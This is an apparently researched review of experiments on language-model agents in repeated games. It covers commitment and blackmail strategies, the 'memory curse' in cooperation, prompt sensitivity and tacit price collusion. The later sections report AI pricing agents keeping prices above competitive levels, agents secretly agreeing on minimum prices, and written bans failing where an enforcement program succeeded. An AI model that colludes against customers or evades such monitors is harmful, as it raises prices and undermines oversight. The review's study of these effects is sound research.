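If both players commit to blackmail, both can end up defecting forever. Two copies of the blackmailing machine cooperate in round 1, defect in round 2, and then stay in P1 because neither cooperates again. Suppose that each player chooses between sending this machine and adapting to whatever the other does, and that two adapting players cooperate.

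| | Column blackmails | Column adapts |
|---|---|---|
| **Row blackmails** | 1, 1 | 3.5, 1.5 |
| **Row adapts** | 1.5, 3.5 | 3, 3 |

This is a game of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one player blackmails and the other gives way, and each player prefers to be the blackmailer. In a third equilibrium, each player blackmails with probability one half. A quarter of all pairs then end up in permanent defection, and the average payoff is 2.25, below the 3 that each player would get if both adapted. Each player also has a reason to commit before learning what the other is doing, which makes it more likely that both will blackmail.

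One solution is to make commitments depend on each other. A player could commit to tit-for-tat if the other makes the same commitment, and to always-defect otherwise. If both do this, each gets 3, and a player who tries blackmail instead gets 1. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues prove in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* that conditional commitments can support every feasible pair of payoffs in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself, even in a game played only once. Some of these pairs are very unequal, so the players still have to agree on one.

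Limiting the size of each commitment can also help. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) studies players who promise to pay each other depending on what they do. If they can all promise unlimited amounts at once, each tries to shift the outcome in its own favor, and the result can be inefficient. The paper instead limits them to small promises over several rounds, and continuing to another round requires everyone's agreement. It proves that this can achieve any outcome that maximizes the total payoff and leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium.

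A player can also commit to a strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile for a learner. McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, simulated a learner that gradually improved its payoff against a fixed strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against most arbitrary strategies, the learner ended up always defecting. Against tit-for-tat, it soon learned to cooperate. It also learned to cooperate against win-stay-lose-shift, but this could take longer and temporarily lower the committed player's payoff. McAvoy and colleagues extend this approach to games whose payoffs change over time, and show that an agent can discover from experience alone a strategy that enforces equal payoffs.

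### Can an AI agent make a credible commitment?

Kalai and colleagues note that a player commits itself by handing its decisions to an agent with irreversible instructions, an idea they trace to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s. Software looks well suited to this role, but the commitment works only if the opponent can learn the strategy and the owner cannot change it. Any claim about how well a language-model agent meets these two conditions is an inference from the theory.

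Freezing the model's weights meets only part of the second condition. The prompt, the temperature and the program around the model also affect how the agent plays, so the owner would have to fix those too. If the weights and prompt are public, an opponent can test a copy, but it still needs assurance that the deployed agent uses them. A third party that both sides trust could provide that assurance by running the agent.

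Even a completely frozen agent may break a commitment, because the model chooses its move afresh in every round. The ten-round plan requires the leader to cooperate in the last round, when it gains nothing by doing so. Some of the models tested with a known last round almost never cooperated in it. They hadn't committed to cooperating, and an explicit instruction might change their behavior, but a follower who knew their record would have reason to doubt such a commitment. It would be more convincing if a short script chose the moves and the model handled everything else, and an opponent can check a four-state table in a minute.

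A public version history provides weaker assurance. It shows how often the owner has changed the agent, but doesn't prevent the next change. It is more useful if the owner also announces changes before they take effect, since the opponent then always knows which strategy it faces.

The owner's ability to update or override the agent weakens some commitments more than others. If an opponent refuses to cooperate with the blackmailing machine, the owner gets 1 per round but could get 3 by replacing the machine with tit-for-tat. An opponent who expects this has good reason to hold out. It loses 50 points by refusing for 100 rounds, but mutual cooperation then earns it 1.5 extra points per round, so it recovers the loss within 34 rounds.

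Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when extra states carry no penalty, so neither owner gains by overriding its agent. Owners will usually want to keep an override anyway, in case the agent malfunctions or circumstances change. The override makes the agent less effective at blackmail but doesn't prevent it from taking part in a fair agreement.

### How language models respond to committed opponents

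Experiments that pit language models against fixed strategies put the models in the follower's position. A committed player needs a follower that notices how its opponent reacts and adjusts its own play. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered model-based agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against 240 well-known strategies. The models did about as well as the best of them, and sometimes better. They also adapted quickly when an opponent changed its strategy mid-game.

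Blackmail and extortion exploit this adaptability. But the models in the tournament also tended to retaliate against defections, which works against an extortioner, as tit-for-tat's results show. A good average score over many opponents doesn't show which tendency would win. To find out, one could check whether a model's cooperation against an extortioner rises towards 100%, which would maximize its own payoff, or falls as the unequal results accumulate.

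Other models may be hard to exploit because they respond poorly to their opponent's strategy. The blackmailing machine would earn little more than 1 per round against a model that almost always defects, as GPT-5 Nano did in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

Blackmail would also fail against the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that often mistook tit-for-tat for always-defect. The blackmailing machine defects even more than tit-for-tat does, and after any defection the model would have to cooperate twice in a row to discover that the machine will cooperate again. A model that won't cooperate even once would never find the response that the blackmailer relies on.

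The two Gemma agents in Garcia Segura's experiment are closer to what the theory describes, because the faster learner did adapt to the shaper. The shaper kept learning, so it wasn't fully committed, but changing more slowly than its opponent still helped it gain an advantage.

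## Do language-model agents cooperate more or less when they remember more?

An agent whose prompt shows no earlier rounds can't reward cooperation or punish defection, so its opponent's best reply is to defect in every round. Even with a window of only one round, two agents can keep cooperating through grim trigger if they expect the game to last.

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium whether the agents see one past round or eighty, provided the extra memory itself doesn't reduce their payoffs. Both agents can ignore the older rounds, and neither gains by looking back further than the other does.

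*CoopEval* points out that constant defection is also an equilibrium at every memory window, so the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

Mistakes could make a longer memory harmful. Suppose two agents cooperate only if every move they remember was cooperative. After one accidental defection, both defect until they have both cooperated by accident in every round they remember. If they remember one round, this has to happen only once, but if they remember 80, it has to happen 80 times in a row. Agents that ignored old rounds wouldn't have this problem, so the effect of a longer memory depends on how agents use it.

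### The Memory Curse experiments

Liu and colleagues tested this with seven open-weight models (models anyone can download), from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B. Copies of the same model played each other in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Trust Game, and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest in the other, who decides whether to share the returns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, both players name a price, and whoever names the lower price gains at the other's expense.

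The prompt showed everyone's decisions from the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. It also stated a 99% chance of another round and included instructions to maximize long-term reward and write out the reasoning. Each combination of model, game and history length had three runs of up to 500 rounds.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the window grew. Liu and colleagues call this the memory curse. They classify the other ten as immune, with cooperation at 95% or more throughout. The table shows cooperation rates, in percent, for some of the 28 combinations.

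| Model and game | Window 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Mistral-7B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 81.7 | 100 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
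| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Trust Game | 5.3 | 100 | 98.0 | 90.2 | 98.3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the change from no memory to one round of memory fits the theory well. With one round, six of the seven models always cooperated and the seventh did so 99.1% of the time. Without memory, cooperation rates ranged from 2.7% to 81.7%, even though defection is then the only equilibrium. One round wasn't always enough in the other games. Gemma-3-12B never contributed to the public good with one round of memory, but contributed 74% of the time with two.

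The size of the later decline varies widely. Mistral-7B in the Trust Game counts as one of the 18 cases, but its cooperation rate fell only from 37.8% at a window of 2 to 34.8% at 80. GPT-OSS-20B's rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by more than 70 percentage points, with most of the drop between a window of 3 (84.9%) and a window of 5 (36.2%).

The count of ten immune combinations is slightly high, because only nine have published rates of 95% or above at every window from 2 upward. The tenth is presumably Qwen in the Trust Game, whose rate falls to 90.2% and then recovers.

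Five of the nine are in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the models cooperated in practically every round once they could see at least one previous round, so their 80-round histories contained almost nothing but cooperation. This shows that a long record of cooperation doesn't reduce cooperation, but not how these models would respond to a long record that included defections.

The cooperation rate can also make behavior look more selfish than it was. In the Traveler's Dilemma, only the highest of the four prices counts as cooperation. With a one-round window, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 0.4% of the time but earned about 4 points per round, compared with 5 for mutual cooperation, so it probably named the second-highest price almost every time.

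### What could explain the decline?

Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, which stays in the prompt for many rounds and provokes more retaliation. On this account, agents with a short window would forgive defections because the record of them soon drops out of the prompt. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people with too long a memory also cooperated less.

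A further experiment tested whether bad starts, rather than window length, explained the differences in cooperation by putting agents with different windows in the same game. When an agent with a 2-round window played the Trust Game with a copy that had an 80-round window, the two cooperated less than a pair with short windows, and the long-window agent defected more than its partner. The gap between partners was 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout. In the public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short window had a cooperation rate 33 percentage points higher than the two long-window copies it played with.

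All the agents in a group play the same rounds, so a bad start can't explain why those that see more of the history cooperate less. The public goods result is easier to interpret than the Trust Game result because all its players have the same role, while the Trust Game has an investor and a recipient.

Trouble handling long prompts can't be the main reason the models cooperate less when they see more history. Liu and colleagues tested this in the Trust Game by keeping the history at 80 rounds but replacing the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, and it recovered less when they left more of the real rounds in place. GPT-OSS-20B's early drop also suggests that prompt length isn't the main cause, since a list of five rounds is short.

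The test shows that the models respond to the contents of the history. That doesn't make it wrong for them to react to old defections. A partner who has cooperated for 78 rounds is a better prospect than one who has defected for most of the game, so a sensible player would treat them differently.

Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the Trust Game with an 80-round window, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it had to decide without reasoning, compared with 6.9% when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model list past defections, which makes another defection easier to justify.

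But the decline can occur without written reasoning. Without it, GPT-OSS-20B's average reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 195 with a window of 2 to 117 with a window of 80, on a scale where constant cooperation earns 200 and constant defection 100. Llama-4-Scout's reward in the Trust Game also fell.

Reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation either. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B earned no more in the public goods game than it would have if nobody had contributed, except with a window of three rounds, where it earned 1.39 points per round out of a possible 1.5. Nothing in the theory makes three rounds special, so some other feature of the prompt may be responsible.

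As the window grew, words about trust and cooperation became rarer in the models' reasoning texts, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. Models in the immune combinations used more forward-looking language. But an agent stuck in mutual defection has less cooperation to write about, so we can't tell from the word counts whether the change in language or the drop in cooperation came first.

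Liu and colleagues therefore trained Mistral-7B further on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game and then tested it in all four games.

| Game | Window 2, before | Window 2, after | Window 80, before | Window 80, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 96.9 | 100 | 85.3 | 100 |
| Public goods | 74.9 | 99.9 | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 25.2 | 71.0 | 16.6 | 95.9 |
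| Trust Game | 37.8 | 92.1 | 34.8 | 100 |

The improvement carried over to three games that weren't in the training data, so the model probably hadn't just memorized which option to pick. The result also shows that even a small model can cooperate when given a long history.

The training result is weaker evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects against long histories specifically. Cooperation also rose sharply at short windows, and in the Trust Game it had hardly declined with longer windows before the training. 98% of the reasoning texts selected for their forward-looking style ended in a cooperative choice, so the training may simply have made the model more cooperative. Training a second copy on cooperative choices with a different style of reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

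The main results have other limits. All seven models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Each combination also had only three runs, which is few given how much the runs differed. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34.2% of the time in the Traveler's Dilemma with a 40-round window, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. One run of near-total cooperation and two of near-total defection would give those numbers. In the main comparison, each model played only with copies of itself, which may share the same tendency to retaliate or forgive.

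### Can a model forgive one defection?

Most of Liu's models had no defection to forgive in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a scripted agent that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. The prompt included the full history, so GPT-4 could see that defection in every later round. It cooperated in the first round and defected in all the later ones.

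GPT-4's continued defection looks like a grudge, but it also raised its score. In this version of the game, a player earns 10 points for defecting against a cooperator and 8 for mutual cooperation. GPT-4 scored 90 points, but would have scored 74 if it had returned to cooperation in round 3. It had also been told that there were ten rounds, which is itself a reason to defect. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other agent would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds, which is the best reply.

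GPT-4 did start cooperating again after the same defection when one sentence added to the prompt said that the other player could make mistakes. According to an earlier version of the study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), it did so from round 3. The experiment didn't vary how many past rounds GPT-4 could see, so it can't show whether GPT-4 would have cooperated again sooner if it could no longer see the defection.

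### How much depends on the wording of the prompt?

If one sentence can restore cooperation, the effect of memory might also depend on the rest of the prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured how much prompt design matters in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximize its payoff, and wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. In separate tests, they changed how the prompt described the game and how it presented past rounds.

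*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, extended the analysis. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each change produced when two copies of a model played each other. Each version of the prompt had 30 runs.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
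| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when its persona was written as a paragraph and 23.0% of the time when the persona was written as a bulleted list. That gap is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rates with 2-round and 80-round windows.

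Prompt wording doesn't account for the memory curse, because an agent's instructions can stay the same while its memory window changes. But a different wording might change which models cooperate less as the window grows, and how much less. A model that cooperates 98% of the time with one persona and 23% with another could appear affected by memory in one study but not in another. Repeating the window comparison with several versions of the prompt would show how far the result generalizes.

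The size of these effects can also depend on whether a model plays a copy of itself. Changing GPT-5.2's persona from a paragraph to a list shifted its cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed opponents, including tit-for-tat and always-defect. That was about a third of the shift when it played a copy of itself. The shift was also larger between copies for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek. When both players become a little less cooperative, each also has more defections to respond to, which may have enlarged some of the swings between Liu's copies too.

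This may also help explain why Akata and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wording. They changed the labels, the order of the options and the units of the payoffs, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version. It was playing a scripted agent that didn't respond to its moves, so small differences couldn't build up between the two players.

Ye and colleagues presented the history as a table or a narrative, each with and without summary statistics such as cooperation rates and total payoffs. The presentation had a statistically significant effect only for GPT-5.2. Gemini's difference was larger but could have been due to chance. These results don't contradict the memory curse, because every version covered the same rounds, and never more than nine.

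They also reveal little about agents that compress their memory, because the statistics were given in addition to the full history. An agent short of space would keep a summary and delete the rest. A summary that reports 95% cooperation might make one old defection seem unimportant, while a note that the partner once cheated could keep affecting the agent's choices indefinitely. Testing this would mean replacing the history with different kinds of summary in games long enough for the agent to need one.

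### Stronger models and changing partners

*CoopEval* varied the history window for stronger models than Liu's, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed partner, their cooperation changed little whether they saw two, three or four past rounds. The two studies are compatible, because most of Liu's models were just as steady over that range and the large declines mostly appeared at longer windows. Neither study shows what a frontier model does with 80 rounds of history that include defections.

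Liu's results and those in *CoopEval* conflict on the effect of reasoning. Across the four social dilemmas in *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash's payoff in repeated play was 63% of the way from universal defection to universal cooperation with reasoning, and 65% without it. Liu's largest gaps came from weaker models with an 80-round window, while the models in *CoopEval* saw only three rounds. Either model strength or window length could explain the conflict.

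When partners change every round, an agent's memory also needs to include how its new partner treated others. In theory, more information should help. If an agent sees only that its partner defected, it can't tell whether the partner was exploiting someone or punishing a defector. It could tell if it also knew what the partner's opponent had done before.

The models showed no sign of benefiting from the records of their partners' past partners. With a fixed partner, they earned on average 59% of the possible gain from cooperation. With changing partners, they earned 32% when they saw only their partner's recent games and 23% when they also saw the records of that partner's past partners. The last two figures are too uncertain to establish that the extra information did harm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with changing partners, the models also cooperated slightly more when windows were shorter.

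The models defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Players lack a history only at the start of a game, so some of that difference may come from what the models had since experienced with other partners.

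## What do the results predict about price collusion among AI agents, and what do experiments show?

Competing sellers face much the same problem as players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They all earn more if everyone keeps prices high, but each can win customers by charging slightly less than the others. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

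### Pricing as a repeated game

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tests language models in a market that also works well as an example. Four firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In every period, all four set their prices at the same time, and firm *i* sells

q_i = e^(4(2 − p_i)) / (1 + e^(4(2 − p₁)) + … + e^(4(2 − p₄)))

units at price p_i. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing.

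In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, every firm charges 1.33 and earns 0.081 per period. A company that owned all four firms would charge 2.05 for each product and earn 0.201 on each. But if three firms charge 2.05, the fourth does best by charging about 1.61, which earns it 0.355 in that period.

A two-state automaton playing grim trigger is enough to sustain the high price. It charges 2.05 until any firm charges less, then 1.33 forever. Against three such machines, a firm that undercuts earns 0.355 once and 0.081 per period afterward, so it gains nothing overall if the discount factor is at least 0.56. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, grim trigger needs only one period of memory.

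The punishment doesn't have to last forever. Undercutting gains a firm 0.154, and each period of competitive prices that follows costs it 0.120, so two such periods are enough to deter a patient firm. A three-state machine can punish for two periods and then return to a price of 2.05.

The theory therefore predicts that a small memory won't prevent collusion. It also predicts that agents penalized for using memory will drop a punishment they never need, because doing so saves states without changing any prices. Collusion also depends on how patient the agents are, and patience is central to the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), where the pricing agents differ from one another.

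The theory doesn't predict the price. Patient firms can sustain any common price between 1.33 and 2.05 in the same way. Lee's firms may charge as little as 0, so three of them could hold the fourth's profit to almost nothing. The folk theorem therefore allows even a common price of 3.00, at which every firm earns less than under competition. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory describes which outcomes can exist but doesn't explain which one a learning process will select.

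### The collusion index

Experiments usually report a profit measure called the collusion index:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

It is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the joint-monopoly profit. The demand formula gives these values when all four firms charge the same price:

| Common price | Profit per firm | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0.081 | 0 |
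| 1.50 | 0.121 | 0.33 |
| 2.05 | 0.201 | 1 |
| 2.50 | 0.132 | 0.42 |
| 3.00 | 0.034 | −0.40 |

A low index can mean that prices are close to competitive, or that they are so high that customers have left. Lee therefore reports prices as well.

### From Q-learners to language models

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had pairs of Q-learning programs set prices in a two-firm version of this market. A Q-learner keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation, and updates an estimate whenever it tries that price. These programs remembered only the previous period's prices, so ten possible prices would give 100 situations, one for each pair. Lee recounts that the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, punish a firm that cut its price, and then return to the high price, which is close to what the three-state machine does.

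*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such programs often need long training, during which competitors may be able to exploit them. Instead of this training, a language model needs only instructions.

In 2024, Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents into the same two-firm market and told them to maximize long-run profit. Each agent saw data from recent periods and its own short notes. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had mentioned coordination to them. Seemingly harmless details of the prompt affected how much more they charged. The agents often wrote in their notes that they were concerned about price wars.

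Lee also cites some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that margins in local duopolies rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Four models in one market

Nearly all the earlier experiments gave every firm the same algorithm. Lee instead used four inexpensive models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash) with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Lee ran each of eleven market compositions 20 times, for 200 periods per run. In four compositions all firms used the same model, in six, two firms used one model and two used another, and in one every firm used a different model.

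The agents knew the cost of production and the number of firms, but not the demand formula. Every period they saw a table of the last 20 periods with all four prices and their own sales and profit. They could also leave themselves a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each. This was far more memory than they needed, since two states are enough to sustain collusion and there are about 10²¹⁶ possible tables with prices to the nearest cent.

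The table below shows averages over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods. The change from mixing is the index minus the average index the same models achieved in markets of their own.

| Firms | Collusion index | Mean price | Change from mixing | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | | 19 |
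| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | +0.16 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | +0.25 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | +0.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | −0.19 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | −0.36 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | −0.15 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | −0.38 | 5 |

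By about period 15, all four firms in a Claude market were charging the same price, between 1.75 and 2.25. Most Gemini markets were similar, but in four runs all the firms stayed at 3.00, the price they had happened to open with. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after firms repeatedly undercut each other by one cent, and the other half ended between 1.6 and 2.2.

GPT-5 Nano, which almost always defected in the ten-round games described earlier, neither competed nor colluded. Its notes contained a rule to stay near its rivals' prices but no profit calculations, so prices followed whichever firm had moved last. They drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2 in fourteen runs and below cost in two. Two GPT firms were enough to keep prices from settling. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

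Customers fared worst in markets with only Gemini firms. Lee's measure of consumer benefit is 1 at competitive prices and 0 under a monopoly. It was −0.19 for four Gemini firms, −0.11 for four GPT firms, and 0.94 when all four models competed.

### Does mixing models lower prices?

The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is no clear evidence that different models find it harder to settle on a common price. The index seems to depend on which models are present. Gemini raised it when combined with Claude or DeepSeek, while Claude lowered it when combined with DeepSeek or GPT.

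Lee traces this to the opening prices. Every Gemini firm in every run started at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped adjusting. A market with Gemini starts at higher prices and tends to stop at higher ones. A market with Claude and DeepSeek starts lower, and DeepSeek's frequent cuts pull prices down further before Claude stops responding.

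The explanation fits the data, but the individual effects are statistically weak. In Lee's main statistical test, none of the seven effects remains significant after a correction for testing all seven. The Gemini–GPT effect was negative in the first batch of ten runs and positive in the second. The drop in the market with one firm per model is better established, since it was nearly the same in both batches and remains significant in a second test.

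### Who collects the profit?

Gemini pushed prices up but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek when paired with them. For example, when Gemini and DeepSeek firms were paired, Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek firms 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. In the six two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT.

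The gap lasted because Gemini seldom lowered its price after a rival undercut it. Lee counted how often a firm lowered its price in the period after a rival had newly undercut it by at least one cent.

| Model | Average opening price | Cuts after a fresh undercut, periods 2–30 | Periods 31–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 | 51% | 22% |
| Claude | 2.50 | 54% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 63% | 31% |
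| GPT | 1.87 | 23% | 30% |

After prices settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. At the average prices above, the demand formula implies that Gemini would have earned about 7% more by matching DeepSeek's price of 1.79, even if DeepSeek had never changed its price in response.

Lee compares the pattern to price leadership, an older theory in which some firms hold up the price while others charge slightly less and take more of the customers. The comparison describes the outcome well but doesn't explain why Gemini keeps its price higher, since the firms are identical apart from the model that runs them.

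The exact ranking may not last. Lee tested one prompt and the cheapest version of each model, and providers replace such models every few months.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, also found that mixing models doesn't reliably reduce collusion. In two-firm markets with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

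### Instructions and enforcement

That experiment was mainly meant to compare ways of stopping collusion. Two firms each chose how much of two products to produce. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm leaving one product to the other. The agents saw the last 30 rounds and kept written notes. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much the firms specialized and dominated individual products compared with the one-shot Nash equilibrium.

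Each of three conditions had 90 runs. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, their prompt contained a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a separate program watched the market and punished firms.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

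The written ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under it. Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations of models.

The enforcer is a small automaton with five states for each firm: active, warning, fined, suspended, and working toward reinstatement. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 100%. Collusion stops being profitable if the penalty times its probability is at least the extra profit, so if collusion adds 100 in profit and the enforcer detects it one time in four, the penalty must be at least 400.

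The enforcer holds the punishment states, so neither firm has to maintain them. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, so the agents mostly responded to actual sanctions and were rarely deterred from the start.

It is less clear how much customers gained. The program checks for specialization and concentration, which the score also measures, so a firm could avoid fines and lower its score by making some of both products without producing more in total. Profits fell by 16%, but the fines themselves may account for part of that.

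### Agents that can talk

Secret communication makes collusion much easier to recognize. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost of 10 competed on price to maximize their own profits. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

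When Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. To tell whether it was, we would need to know how high the matched price was, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if they competed it down to just above 10.

Anthropic attributes such results partly to the agents' similarity, since copies of a model in similar situations tend to make the same choice. This doesn't always lead to cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. Lee's four Gemini firms also chose alike, all setting an opening price of 3.00.

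### Do high prices depend on threats?

In the two-state machine, the high price lasts because an undercut would trigger a loss. Several economists doubt that the same threat keeps prices high in the experiments.

One alternative explanation is that the programs haven't experimented enough. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues showing that programs can appear to collude when they haven't discovered that undercutting is profitable.

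The four Gemini markets that stayed at 3.00 are probably an example. Each firm earned 0.034 per period. A firm that cut its price to 1.79 would have earned about 0.54, sixteen times as much. Even if the others had then charged competitive prices forever, it would have earned 0.081 per period, more than double. A threat to return to competition therefore can't explain why no firm cut its price. In their notes, the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

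The learning rule also affects prices. Lee reports that Asker and colleagues found that prices depend on whether an algorithm learns only from the profits it earned or also from those it would have earned at other prices. Bichler and colleagues compared seven standard learning programs in a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller, running every pairing for ten million periods. Of the 21 pairings without a program called UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices.

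UCB picks the price with the highest optimistic profit estimate, so it keeps testing prices it has rarely tried. Two UCB programs stayed near the highest allowed price, at 0.93 on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the ceiling). They learned only from their own profits and never used the rival's price, so neither could follow a rule such as "punish if the other undercuts". A likely reason for the high prices is that the two copies test the same prices at about the same time. If they always charge the same price, neither gets data on what it would earn by charging less than the other.

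Bichler and colleagues also report a theoretical result about regret, the profit a seller missed by not pricing differently. One kind of learner compares each price it charged with every alternative, checking, for example, whether 9 would have earned more in the periods when it charged 10. If both sellers learn until no such replacement would help, competition drives profits down to at most one price step. A weaker kind of learner checks only whether one fixed price would have earned more over all periods. Two of these can keep prices high, because if their prices rise and fall together, there may be no single price that would have earned more.

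Even a seller that learns well can end up charging a high price without facing any threat. Suppose two sellers have no costs, can charge any whole number from 1 to 10, and compete each period for one customer, who buys from the cheaper seller. Seller A tosses a coin each period to decide whether to charge 4 or 9, whatever B does. Seller B looks for the price that earns it the most on average.

If B charges 3, it makes every sale and earns 3 per period. If it charges 8, it sells only when A charges 9, but it earns 4 per period on average. So B charges 8, and the customer pays 4 half the time and 8 the other half. A earns 2 per period on average. In a one-shot equilibrium, neither seller would average more than 1.

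A's prices never depend on B's, so A can't use them to threaten B. A does need to commit to its prices, because once B charges 8, A could charge 7 and take every sale. But B would then learn to charge less.

Language models sometimes produce a similar pattern. In some of Bichler and colleagues' markets, one agent set a high price and its rival learned to price just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to make some sales, then raised it again.

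The same model can evidently behave like quite different automata depending on the program around it. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that saw the raw price history and chose one price every period kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and set probabilities over a range of prices every 25 periods moved towards competition. The form in which agents received their history may explain the difference, but the agents also differed in how they chose prices and how often.

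Competitive prices can also take a long time to emerge. Pairs of standard programs that learned only from their own results took a median of about 600,000 periods to reach them, which is more than a year at one price change per minute.

### What evidence would settle it?

An experimenter can test whether threats keep prices high by changing one firm's price. Suppose all four firms in Lee's market have settled at 2.05. The experimenter makes one of them charge 1.61 for a single period, then lets it choose freely again. If threats keep the price high, the other firms should cut their prices in response, the firm that undercut them should lose more than the 0.154 it gained, and prices should eventually recover.

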